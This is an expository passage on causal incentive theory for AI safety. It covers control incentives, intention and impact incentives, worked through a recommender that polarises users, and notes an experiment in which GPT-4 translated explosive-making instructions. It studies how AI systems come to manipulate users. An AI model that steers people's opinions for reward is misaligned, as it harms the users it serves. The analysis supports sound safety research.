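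A theorem makes a similar suggestion precise for dependence. Meek (2013, first published in 1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, calls a distribution faithful to a graph if its only independences are those that d-separation implies. The coin example is unfaithful, because X is independent of D despite the arrow between them. Meek proves that for discrete variables the unfaithful distributions have measure zero, so drawing all the probabilities at random from any smooth distribution would produce an unfaithful one with probability zero. In the proof, each extra independence requires the probabilities to satisfy a polynomial equation. The solutions of such an equation have no volume, just as a curve has no area, and because a graph has only finitely many possible independences, the solutions for all of them together have no volume either.

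Meek's theorem is not enough to establish an incentive, because one variable can depend on another without any change in expected utility. Suppose a gambler chooses whether to stake 1 or 2 on a fair coin, and his utility U is the amount he wins or loses. The graph is a single arrow from his decision D to U. U is ±1 if he stakes 1 and ±2 if he stakes 2, so the distribution is faithful to the graph if he sometimes chooses each stake. But the average of U is 0 for either stake, so there is no incentive on U, even though U passes the test. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives a general version of this example, in which one variable is the product of another and independent noise with an average of zero.

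For the graph D → X → U, a short calculation fills the gap when D and X have two values each. Let a and b be the probabilities that X = 1 after D = 1 and D = 0, and let u₁ and u₀ be the average utilities when X is 1 and 0. The difference that the decision makes through X is

(a − b)(u₁ − u₀).

This is zero only if a = b or u₁ = u₀. Numbers drawn at random would satisfy neither equation, so almost every model with this graph has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues' theorem for graphs in general is weaker, since it guarantees only that at least one model has the incentive.

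"Almost every" also depends on how the models are drawn. A lamp that always follows its switch has probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, so a random draw would never produce it, although engineers often build such devices. In the greenhouse, an analyst who drew the plants' chances of survival at 20 and 21 degrees independently would almost always find a difference. If she instead varied the fan's power and the temperature that kills the plants, small changes would leave the plants equally safe at both temperatures, and the incentive would stay absent.

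A path through the decision is even weaker evidence of value of control. Mr Jones would gain from a better forecast because watering is better than not watering in the sun but worse in the rain. If watering were better in both, he would water every day and no forecast could help him. This would remain true after small changes to the payoffs or probabilities, so such models are not exceptional even in Meek's sense.

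### Two graphs with the same probabilities

The theorems take the graph as given. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of one decision problem to show how much depends on the graph, and Carey gives equations for both. The decision D is 0 or 1, and another variable W copies it. U equals W + D in the first model and 2D in the second, so only the first has an arrow from W to U.

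| | D = 0 | D = 1 | D = 1, with W forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U = W + D** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **U = 2D** | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first two columns agree, so the models give the same probabilities under every policy, and the optimal decision is 1 in both. The last column is the nested counterfactual with d = 0, since W would have been 0 under that decision. It shows an instrumental control incentive on W in the first model but not in the second. Telling the models apart would require intervening on W without changing D.

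Both works add that W has positive value of control in the first model. This is true only if W can exceed 1, because the agent can already make W equal to 1. If W could be 2, a wizard could raise utility from 2 to 3.

A second pair of diagrams differs only in the direction of the arrow between W and Y. U is again W + D, but W is now 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y always has the same value as W. The agent chooses D = 1 and gets 1.5 on average. If W copies Y, setting Y to 1 raises this to 2. If Y copies W, setting Y has no effect on U. Y therefore has positive value of control only when W copies Y. Neither diagram has an instrumental control incentive on Y, because the decision doesn't affect W or Y.

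An analyst who is unsure whether one variable affects another should usually draw the arrow. A function may ignore one of its inputs, so the larger graph also fits a system without that effect, and anything the larger graph rules out is absent from the real system. However, the tests rule out less on the larger graph. Arrows into the decision need more care when the analyst tests for value of control. For example, if she wrongly believes that Mr Jones can see the weather from his window, she will conclude that he has no use for a better forecast.

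She can also be wrong about value of control if she forgets a common cause, for example if she hasn't noticed that rain delays the newspaper. This omission doesn't mislead her about instrumental control incentives, because that test depends only on effects traced forwards from the decision.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that needing to know the causal relationships is a weakness, though all causal models share it. They consider it less serious for designers, because many of the relationships follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. They also note that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams.

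### Inferring incentives without a causal model

In their post on incentives, Everitt and colleagues argue that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without a graph, using only data on how the variables vary together. They rely on a paper by Miller and colleagues about the incentives that a decision rule creates for the people it judges.

Miller and colleagues' running example is a company that screens applicants for software jobs partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who find this out will contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule improves their skill. If skilled people tend to contribute but contributing doesn't build skill, the rule only makes applicants look better. Miller and colleagues say the rule incentivises improvement if average skill rises as a result, and gaming if it does not.

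Suppose a procedure for designing such rules takes as input the joint distribution of all the variables and how hard it is for applicants to change each one. It returns a rule that brings about improvement, or reports failure if no such rule exists. Miller and colleagues prove that this procedure could also be used to find the directions of causal arrows. To find which way the arrow between A and B points, the user treats B as the quality to improve and specifies that people can change only A. The procedure returns a rule if the arrow runs from A to B, and reports failure if it runs from B to A, because changing A then cannot affect B.

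Someone who already knows which variables are directly connected can orient the whole graph with one use per arrow. Observational data alone is not generally enough to do this, so any procedure that succeeds must rely on causal knowledge from another source. The proof assumes that people can always improve an effect on average by changing its cause, but the gambler cannot improve the average outcome by changing the stake.

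The theorem is therefore about designing incentives for other people. Everitt and colleagues list extending it to other types of incentive as future work. For instrumental control incentives, however, the models U = W + D and U = 2D already show that probabilities are not always enough to determine whether the incentive is present. No policy could reveal a difference between the two models, yet only one of them has the incentive.

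A correct graph may not be enough either. Miller and colleagues describe a rule that rewards only a consequence of the quality it is meant to improve. Such a rule can encourage gaming, but it brings about improvement if people find it easier to change the consequence together with a cause of the quality than to change the consequence alone. The arrows in the graph do not determine which change is easier.

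### Choosing the variables and the utility

Even an analyst who knows every causal relationship has to decide what counts as one variable. The recommender graph has separate nodes for the user's original and influenced opinions. A single node for "opinions" would create a cycle, since opinions affect the recommender's model of the user, which affects the posts, which affect opinions.

Other choices leave the graph acyclic but change the result of a test. Suppose the posts affect a user's political views but not her mood, and her clicks depend on her mood but not her views. Neither variable lies on a directed path from the posts to the clicks, so both fail the test for an instrumental control incentive. If the analyst merges them into one variable called "state of mind", that variable has an arrow from the posts and an arrow to the clicks, so it passes. The real system still has no instrumental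 control incentive on her state of mind, because the posts change only her views, which don't affect her clicks.

Merging variables into one node errs on the side of reporting an incentive, as long as the merged node keeps all the arrows of its parts. If any part is on a path from the decision to utility, the merged node is too. But the analyst then doesn't know which part the result is about. If the posts did affect mood, only mood would meet the criterion after the node was split, which would be useful to a designer who wanted to protect people's political views.

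Leaving a variable out is riskier. A graph with a single arrow from posts to clicks can be an accurate model of the small recommender, even though posts affect clicks partly by changing opinions. But because the graph has no node for opinions, an analyst cannot use it to rule out an incentive to change them.

She must also include everything the agent is trying to maximise. The neighbour's rain gauge fails the test because Mr Jones does not care what it reads. If the neighbour started using the gauge to charge him for stray water, the charge would be a new utility node and the gauge would pass. For a trained system, the relevant utility is whatever the training rewards, which may differ from what the designers want.

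### The size of an incentive

The tests give only yes-or-no answers. Everitt and colleagues say that the tests cannot help with comparisons, such as which of two incentives is stronger, and in a later post they leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

In the earlier coin example, the value of control and the effect of the decision through X can both vary while the graph stays the same. Let r be the probability that X matches the decision, with r at least one half. The agent chooses D = 1 and gets r on average. Control of X would raise this to 1, so the value of control is 1 − r. If the agent still chose D = 1 but X took the value it would have had under D = 0, the agent would get 1 − r on average, so the effect of its decision through X is 2r − 1.

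| Probability r that X matches D | Value of control of X | Effect of the decision through X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two measures move in opposite directions, because an agent with more influence over X gains less from a wizard who could set X for it. X passes both tests in every row. At r = 0.51 the incentive is present but almost negligible. Meek had this sort of case in mind when he suggested that near violations of faithfulness were the interesting problem for anyone learning from data.

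Software can do both kinds of analysis. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library for causal influence diagrams. The user lists the arrows and says which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. For a graph with one decision, the library then finds the nodes that pass the tests for value of control, value of information, instrumental control incentives and response incentives. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to changes in it.

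If the user also supplies the probabilities and payoffs, PyCID can find an optimal policy and calculate expected utility, with or without an intervention. It can calculate the numerical value of information and the total effect of setting a variable to one value instead of another. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* lists a release that added the numerical value of control.

A model on the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page shows why it helps to calculate the value of control as well as check the graph. A state S is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the agent observes it and chooses −1 or 1, and utility is the product of the two. S passes the graphical test for value of control because it has an arrow to utility. But the agent can already get the maximum utility of 1 by matching S, so the value of control of S is 0. Observing S is worth 1, because the agent would average 0 without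 it.

PyCID stores the relationships between variables as tables of conditional probabilities. These tables are enough to compute value of information and value of control, but not always the effect behind an instrumental control incentive. In graphs like that of the app that greets its user, this effect can differ between models with the same probabilities.

### Agents that are not optimal

Both definitions assume that the agent chooses optimally. This assumption matters least when the directed-path test rules out an instrumental control incentive, since that result holds under every policy. It matters more when the analyst rules out value of control, because Mr Jones could gain from controlling the newspaper if he based his watering on it.

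Value of control also assumes that the agent adapts its policy to the control it gains. Everitt and colleagues say that value of information, similarly, only makes sense for Mr Jones if he adjusts his watering to what he can see. An agent that kept its old policy might gain much less from a wizard, as the recommender would if it kept showing the polarising post.

An incentive is a property of the optimal policy, which an agent may never find if the stakes are small. Suppose an agent learns by trial and error in the model with r = 0.51. If it tries each decision 100 times, there is about a 42 per cent chance that the worse decision will do at least as well overall as the better one. The agent could easily settle on the worse decision, D = 0, which would lower its expected utility by only 0.02.

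### Carey's assessment

In the final chapter of his 2024 thesis, Carey says these models have succeeded in organising problems in AI safety that had seemed unrelated. He is less satisfied with their practical use, since only a handful of later works had applied the incentive concepts in experiments. He mentions one by Ward and colleagues, who devised a behavioural counterpart of the instrumental control incentive for language models.

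Carey suspects that one obstacle is the amount of causal knowledge required. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users' preferences, designers need to know either how the recommender represents this influence or how the preferences would develop without it. Most advanced AI systems did not use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive. Removing the incentive may also make the system perform worse.

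A 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt gives one reason for hope. As Carey describes it, an agent that achieves its goals robustly across many different interventions must know the causal structure of its environment. Designers might be able to extract the graph from such an agent. Carey doubts this will always work, because real systems cannot cope with every change to their surroundings and so need not have learned the whole structure. What they have learned may be spread over thousands or millions of numerical weights, where it is hard to read or alter.

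He also thinks the restriction to presence or absence limits the theory's relevance to safety. Whether people can control a system may depend on exactly how it responds to their instructions, but a graph shows only that it could respond. He therefore recommends that researchers start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

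The graphical tests do not require estimating nested counterfactuals, which no experiment can observe, but measuring the strength of an incentive would. The theorem of Richens and Everitt does not solve this problem, since it implies only that agents know the effects of interventions. Carey concludes that researchers who want to measure incentives from realistic data will have to assume that certain variables are independent or find new definitions that are easier to test.

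## Means, side effects and intentions

If an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable, its influence over that variable changes its expected utility, but the agent may not be trying to have that influence. Suppose all the recommender's users are like those in group B. A polarising post by itself gets 8 clicks from them and a neutral one 5, but a polarised opinion reduces clicks by 3. The recommender shows the polarising post and gets 5.6 clicks on average, but it would get 7.7 if the post affected opinions only as a neutral one does. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though polarisation only reduces the clicks it gets from the better post.

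To separate this case from one where the recommender polarises users on purpose, we need a definition of intention.

### Securing the outcome in advance

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to light the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will cause both.

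Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making*, turned this test into a definition of intention for influence diagrams. The agent's intention is a smallest set of nodes whose values, if guaranteed, would make some other action at least as good as the one it chose. They used the definition to explain people's judgements about trolley problems, in which a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one.

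Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, restated the idea for structural causal models. Written with policies instead of single actions, an agent that follows π intends to influence X if X belongs to a set of variables Y such that

E_π[U] ≤ max over π′ in REF(π) of E_π′[U_{Y_π}],

and no smaller subset of Y satisfies the inequality. REF(π) is a reference set of policies that the agent could have followed instead. On the right, the agent follows π′, but the variables in Y take the values they would have had under π.

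The recommender shows the polarising post under π and the neutral one under π′. The calculation uses the same four combinations of post and opinion as before.

| Post shown | Opinions as after | Clicks if polarised opinions add 3 | Clicks if polarised opinions remove 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polarising | polarising post | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| neutral | neutral post | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| polarising | neutral post | 4.3 | 7.7 |
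| neutral | polarising post | 7.4 | 2.6 |

The test for a control incentive keeps the polarising post and changes the opinions. This lowers clicks from 6.4 to 4.3 in the original example and raises them from 5.6 to 7.7 in the new one, so the incentive is present in both. The test for intention keeps the polarised opinions and changes the post. In the original example, this raises clicks from 6.4 to 7.4. If the opinions were polarised anyway, the recommender would rather show the neutral post, so it intended to influence opinions. In the new example, the same change lowers clicks from 5.6 to 2.6. The recommender would still prefer the polarising post, so it did not intend the influence.

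The requirement that Y be as small as possible keeps side effects out. If Bob had both the money and the destruction of the car secured, he would not light the fire, but securing the money alone is enough, so the car does not belong in the set. (Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, restates the requirement so that it compares only those smaller sets that still contain the variable in question. That version would let the car back in, because securing the car alone is not enough.)

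### Several reasons for one decision

The definition uses a set of variables because people often act for several reasons. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction, and who would keep her money if she could have only one of these benefits. The benefits explain the donation together but not individually. She also receives the charity's newsletter, which adds nothing to the explanation and so is not part of her intention.

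The result therefore depends on which variables the analyst includes. Suppose the polarising post is also more attractive, with 6 clicks by itself against 5 for the neutral post, and a polarised opinion again adds 3. The polarising post then gets 6 + 2.4 = 8.4 clicks. With the polarised opinions secured, the neutral post would get only 7.4, so in the three-node graph the recommender does not intend to influence opinions. Adding the clicks to the set does not change this, because securing the clicks would be enough without the opinions.

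Suppose the analyst adds a node for the post's appeal between the post and the clicks. Securing only the appeal would give the neutral post 6.3 clicks, securing only the opinions would give it 7.4, and securing both would give it 8.4. The recommender now intends both, although nothing about the system has changed. Both graphs have a control incentive on opinions, since clicks would fall from 8.4 to 6.3 if the polarising post left opinions as a neutral post would.

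Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this dependence on the model. In one trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track, so a diverted trolley will still hit the five people unless hitting the man on the side track stops it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, someone who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model instead has a single variable for his death, and his death stops the trolley, that person intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the single variable appropriate if the person cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

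The reference set matters too. In another of their examples, a philanthropist called Daniel values each school and each clinic he supports at 1, and running any programme costs him 1. His options are:

- programme A, with 5 schools and 4 clinics, worth 8
- programme B, with 2 schools and 5 clinics, worth 6
- doing nothing, worth 0.

He chooses programme A. If he compares it with both alternatives, securing the 5 schools is enough to make programme B better, since B would then give him 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so he intends to support only the schools. If he compares it only with doing nothing, he would rather do nothing only if both the schools and the clinics were secured, so he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer this result and suggest using a natural default, such as doing nothing, as the reference. The control incentive does not depend on a choice of reference, because it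 is enough for at least one alternative decision to make a difference.

### Intending a particular outcome

A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to influence whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the patient dies in surgery. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition of intending a particular value of a variable. An agent intends to bring about X = x if it intends to influence X, its action could lead to x, and x has the highest expected utility of all the values its action could lead to.

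They admit that this fits poorly when the outcome depends largely on chance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize, but it would be strange to say that they intend to win it.

Ward and colleagues show that requiring an intended outcome to be the best possible one can also give the wrong answer for a recommender. In their example, some users fall asleep with the app running, which the recommender cannot influence. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in ten does this and leaves the app on for 10 hours. The others watch a gripping series for 2 hours but turn off a dull one at once. The gripping series then averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 hours, and the dull one averages 1 hour. The best possible outcome is 10 hours, so under the 2018 definition the recommender intends users to leave the app on for 10 hours and does not intend anybody to watch for 2.

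Ward and colleagues correct this by securing a variable only in some cases. A setting is one combination of values of the background variables. For each variable in Y, the analyst chooses a set of settings in which to secure it, and W stands for all these choices. The agent intentionally causes the value of X in a given setting if that setting is among those chosen for X and there is an alternative policy π′ with

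E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U_{Y_{π|W}}],

where neither the set of variables nor any of the sets of settings could be smaller. On the right, Y takes the values it would have had under π in the chosen settings, and behaves normally under π′ in all the others.

Guaranteeing 10 hours from a sleeping user changes nothing, because the user would leave the app on anyway. Those settings are therefore excluded, and the recommender intends only the 2 hours from users who stay awake.

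In the original example of the two posts, ε_O is a number from 1 to 10 that determines how a user responds. The neutral post gets 5.3 clicks, and each number from 2 to 8 for which the analyst guarantees a polarised opinion adds 0.3. Four of these seven numbers bring the total to 6.5, enough to match the polarising post's 6.4, while three bring it only to 6.2. Each of the seven belongs to some set of four, so the recommender intentionally polarises all users with numbers from 2 to 8. It does not intentionally polarise users with the number 1, because either post would polarise them.

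The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs about causes. Ward and colleagues use an example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis believes the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he did not intentionally cause either death.

### Enough to explain the choice, or needed for it

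Carey calls this kind of intention "additive", because it gives the alternative policy the original policy's influence. He adds a "subtractive" kind, which takes the influence away from the original policy. If π is better than π′, there is subtractive intent to influence X if X belongs to a smallest set Y such that

E_π[U_{Y_π′}] ≤ E_π′[U].

In the original example, the polarising post would get 4.3 clicks if opinions were as they are after the neutral post, fewer than the neutral post's 5.3. The recommender would therefore do better to switch posts if it lost its influence over opinions, so it also has subtractive intent. In the example where polarised opinions reduce clicks, losing that influence raises clicks to 7.7, so the recommender has neither kind of intent.

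An agent can have additive intent without subtractive intent when a decision works in two ways at once. Suppose a host can invite a guest by pressing a button that sends both a letter and an email, and the guest will come if either arrives. The host gets 1 if the guest comes and 0 otherwise. The graph has a node for the letter but none for the email. If the letter were certain to arrive, the host would not need to press the button, so she has additive intent to influence the letter. But if she pressed it and the letter went missing, the guest would still come because of the email. She therefore has no subtractive intent to influence the letter, and no instrumental control incentive on it.

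If the guest needs the letter for the address and the email for the door code, the result reverses. Losing the letter reduces the host's payoff from 1 to 0, so she has subtractive intent to influence the letter and a control incentive on it. She has no additive intent, because even with the letter secured she would have to press the button to send the email. These results again depend on the model, because if the email had its own node, it could form a set with the letter, and the host would have both kinds of intent to influence the letter in both versions.

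Subtractive intent is closer to the control incentive because both start from what the agent does and change one of its effects. Carey says that the incentive indicates a fall in performance and that subtractive intent requires a large enough fall. But the incentive's condition also covers changes that improve performance.

### Why the graphical test is the same

An agent can therefore have either an intention or a control incentive without the other. Even so, Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as a control incentive, which is whether a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node. Carey proves that this test applies to both additive and subtractive intent.

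If there is no such path, then either no policy can change X or no change to X can affect utility. Securing X then leaves expected utility unchanged, so removing X from the set Y does not affect the inequality. A smallest set therefore cannot contain X. This holds for every policy and every alternative.

If there is a path, the copying model that proves completeness for the control incentive also works for intention. Every node on the path copies the one before it, so the agent chooses D = 1 and gets 1. If X were guaranteed to be 1, the agent could choose 0 and still get 1, so it has additive intent. If the agent chose 1 but X were 0, it would get 0, which is no better than choosing 0, so it also has subtractive intent.

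The agreement arises because the graph has the same arrow from opinions to clicks whether polarised opinions add 3 clicks or remove 3. No graphical test can distinguish a means from a drawback, so any definition that treats them differently must use the model's functions and probabilities.

### Impact incentives

A system may also change a variable that has no effect on its utility. Suppose the polarising post gets 6 clicks and the neutral post gets 5, whatever the user's opinion, so the graph has no arrow from opinions to clicks. The polarising post is optimal. It would still get 6 clicks if users had the opinions of a neutral post's audience, so there is no control incentive on opinions. There is also no intention to influence opinions, because the neutral post would still get only 5 clicks if the polarised opinions were guaranteed. The recommender nevertheless polarises seven users in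 ten who would otherwise have stayed moderate.

Carey's impact incentive covers this pure side effect. Its definition requires a baseline policy π₀, a distance δ between values of X, and a threshold c above zero. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(X_π, X_π₀)] > c.

Here X_π is the value of X under π, and X_π₀ is its value for the same background variables under the baseline. (The printed definition limits X to variables that are not downstream of the decision, where no impact is possible. The theorem that follows it requires the opposite, so this must be a slip.)

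Let the baseline be the neutral post, and let the distance be 1 if the two opinions differ and 0 if they agree. The posts lead to different opinions in users with numbers from 2 to 8, so the average distance is 0.7, and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.7. The average distance is also 0.7 when polarised opinions add clicks and when they remove them, because the recommender shows the same post in all three cases. With a baseline that polarises nobody, it would be 0.8. If the baseline is itself an optimal policy, there is no impact incentive. "Incentive" has a looser meaning here than before, since the recommender may gain nothing from the impact.

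A graph admits an impact incentive on X if and only if both X and some utility node are downstream of the decision, though not necessarily on the same path. The neighbour's rain gauge meets this condition because Mr Jones's sprinkler affects both the gauge and his lawn, but the gauge does not meet the condition for a control incentive.

The proof has two parts:

- **Soundness.** If X is not downstream of the decision, its value is the same under every policy, so the distance is always 0. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, and the baseline's distance from itself is 0.
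- **Completeness.** If both are downstream, let every node on the way to X and on the way to utility copy the decision. Every optimal policy chooses 1, which makes X equal to 1. Under a baseline that always chooses 0, X is 0.

Every chance variable X that passes the test for a control incentive also passes this one, because a path from the decision through X to utility makes both X and utility descendants of the decision.

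### Penalising impact

Carey cites proposals by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) and Krakovna and colleagues (2018) to reduce side effects with impact measures, which penalise side effects in the objective. In the example with 6 and 5 clicks, the designer could subtract a penalty λ for each user whose opinion differs from what it would have been after a neutral post. The polarising post would then score 6 − 0.7λ and the neutral post would still score 5, so the neutral post becomes optimal when λ is above 10/7, or about 1.43.

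The penalised recommender has the least possible impact for the average number of clicks it achieves, because any policy that got as many clicks with less impact would score better.

The penalty also gives the recommender a new control incentive, because opinions now affect its score. With λ = 2, it shows the neutral post and scores 5. If users had the opinions that a polarising post would produce, it would score only 5 − 1.4 = 3.6. The recommender also intends its influence on opinions, because if they were guaranteed to stay as the neutral post leaves them, it would switch to the polarising post and score 6. So a designer who adds the penalty to stop the recommender from steering opinions makes it steer them towards the baseline.

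With λ = 1, the penalty is too small to stop the recommender from showing the polarising post. The recommender scores 5.3, which is 0.7 lower than it would be without the post's effect on opinions. The control incentive is present, but the recommender doesn't intend to polarise anyone.

Calculating the penalty requires knowing what the same user would have thought after a different post, which no experiment can reveal. If the two posts' effects on a user were independent, the average distance would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 instead of 0.7, although the proportion of polarised users after each post would not change. Carey points out that designers can avoid this problem by comparing the distributions of opinions under the two policies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They could estimate both distributions by showing the posts to different groups. But changes in opposite directions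 can cancel out. If a series of posts turned every left-wing user right-wing and vice versa, and the two groups were the same size, the divergence would be zero.

### One learner, two graphs

Whether an effect is a means or a side effect can depend on what the analyst treats as the agent. Carey illustrates this with Q-learning, in which a program learns to estimate the reward that will follow each available action and then picks the action with the highest estimate.

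Suppose the program makes one decision, which affects the next state of its environment, and that state determines its reward. If the analyst treats the whole learner as an agent that maximises reward, the causal graph has a directed path from the decision through the next state to the reward. The next state therefore meets the criterion for a control incentive.

The analyst could instead treat only the part of the program that picks the action as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The decision affects the estimate directly, because the program looks up the value for the action it is considering. The decision still affects the next state, but no path leads from the next state to the estimate. The next state therefore meets the criterion for an impact incentive but not the one for a control incentive.

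Both graphs describe the same program taking the same actions. If its learned estimates are accurate, its effect on the next state will be just as well adapted to getting reward in the second graph as in the first, so calling that effect a side effect would give false reassurance. Everitt and colleagues similarly point out that when one component of a system chooses actions and another scores them, the component that chooses can behave as if it were trying to control the state, even though it does not meet the definition for a single agent.

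In the recommender with 6 and 5 clicks, by contrast, the effect on opinions is incidental. If a new design reversed the two posts' effects on opinions, the recommender would still show the post with 6 clicks. A Q-learner that retrained after a similar change to the next state would change its actions. Carey suggests that a more basic account of which variables are decisions might remove the ambiguity, but notes that existing proposals still depend on how the modeller divides up the system.

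### Prediction

The impact incentive is the most direct of these concepts for predicting what will happen to users' opinions, because it is defined by comparing the opinions under every optimal policy with those under the baseline. But it can't be used to predict what would happen if circumstances changed.

An agent's intentions help distinguish the outcomes it seeks from side effects. Suppose a recommender shows users a polarising post instead of a neutral one. If something else were going to polarise the same users anyway, a recommender that intended to polarise them would switch to the neutral post, while one that regarded polarisation as a drawback would not. Ward and colleagues use this difference in a behavioural test of intention that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove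 that the test agrees with their main definition of intention if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and departs from its alternative policy only when doing so strictly increases its utility.

They apply the test to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. A program trained on that version keeps running to the end even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin is not enough to explain its behaviour. A program trained with the coin in various places stops heading for the end once it has the coin, which is evidence that it intends to get the coin.

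The test is harder to interpret for language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations: the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the new wording may have changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The added sentence was meant to guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive, but it also gave the model information. These demonstrations used individual prompts, so they are better evidence of how the test works than of what GPT-4 generally intends.

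The control incentive best predicts what an agent would do with finer control. In the example where polarised opinions remove clicks, the recommender would gain 2.1 clicks if it could show the polarising post without its usual effect on opinions. If its designers later made this possible, the recommender would do it. The test for intention would not predict this, because the recommender did not previously intend to influence opinions.

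### Blame

The case for considering intention is strongest when assigning blame. The doctrine of double effect, an ethical principle for actions with both good and bad results, distinguishes harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) lists three conditions for permitting such an action: the agent does not intend the harm, the harm is not a means to the benefit, and the benefit significantly outweighs the harm. A recommender that polarises users to get their clicks fails the second condition. One that loses clicks by polarising users meets the first two but might still fail the third.

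The law holds people responsible for some harms they did not aim at. Ashton considers a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He would be happy to get the money without the explosion, so he does not directly intend to kill the passengers. Courts in England and Wales can still convict him of murder, based on what lawyers call oblique intent, if the deaths were a "virtual certainty" and he knew it.

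Ashton's formal version requires that the agent directly intends some other result, and that the side effect has a probability above a threshold C, given either the action alone or the action and the intended result together. The second option covers unreliable bombs, such as one with only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but they are certain to die if the owner gets his money.

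A polarising post polarises a given user with probability 0.8, which is not a virtual certainty. But if the recommender shows it to ten users who respond independently, the chance that it polarises at least one of them is over 99.9999 per cent. Whether the recommender obliquely intends polarisation therefore depends on whether the outcome is defined as a given user's opinion or as the presence of any polarised user.

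Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blameworthiness that does not depend on intention. It starts with how much more likely the action made the outcome than an alternative would have, and reduces this if the alternative was more costly:

blameworthiness = (increase in probability) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N.

A larger N makes costs matter less, and the analyst uses the alternative that gives the highest result. If the neutral post has no extra cost, the recommender's degree of blameworthiness for polarising a user is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, whether the polarisation adds clicks, removes them or makes no difference. Blame can therefore apply to side effects, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give no praise for a good outcome that the agent did not intend.

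People's judgements about intention are less consistent than any of these definitions. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) describes the Knobe effect using the case of a chief executive who starts a programme purely for profit and says that he does not care how it affects the environment. If the programme harms the environment, people judge that he harmed it intentionally, but if it helps, they judge that he did not help intentionally. He intends neither effect by the test of securing the outcome. Ward and colleagues do not have to explain these judgements, because they distinguish the intention with which somebody acts from whether an action is intentional. But a jury or the public may not make this distinction.

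### Design

Designers who know the graph can often avoid choosing between the control incentive and intention. If no directed path leads from the decision through opinions to the objective, the recommender has neither a control incentive on opinions nor any intention to influence them. This is the strongest argument for using the control incentive as a design tool, because one check of the arrows can rule out both without a reference set or a model of the agent's beliefs.

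The check does not protect opinions from side effects. If the worry is that a recommender will manipulate its users, Carey therefore recommends removing the path through opinions from its objective. Users' opinions could still change, for example because they discover new interests, and this may be welcome. If the designers instead want opinions to stay near a known baseline whatever the source of the change, an impact measure is more suitable. Carey gives the example of political content creators who draw users towards extremism. A recommender whose objective does not depend on opinions would have no incentive to resist them, while one with an impact measure could have an incentive to suppress their posts. The impact measure could also lead it to suppress posts that introduce users to harmless new interests, unless its designers can specify in advance which changes they want to prevent.

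## Several variables and several decisions

Controlling two variables together can be worth more or less than controlling each alone is worth in total. Suppose a safe-deposit box has two locks, where X is 1 when the first is open and Y is 1 when the second is open. Both are normally 0, and a thief's utility is 1 only if both are 1. Control of one lock is worth nothing to him, since the other keeps the box shut, but control of both is worth 1. If a house has two doors and opening either would let him in, control of each door is worth 1, and control of both is also worth only 1.

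For a set of variables, the decision-maker chooses a new function for every member. The value of control of X and Y together is therefore

max over π, g_X and g_Y of E_π[U_{g_X, g_Y}] − max over π of E_π[U].

Adding a variable to the set cannot reduce this value, because the decision-maker can leave the new variable's function as it was.

An analyst who calculated the value of control one variable at a time would conclude that neither lock needs guarding. The graphical test avoids this mistake because each lock has an arrow to utility and so passes on its own. If no member of a set passes, control of the whole set has no value in any model with that graph. The proof for a single variable also works for sets, since replacing several functions at once leaves the graph unchanged.

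### Which variables are worth forcing

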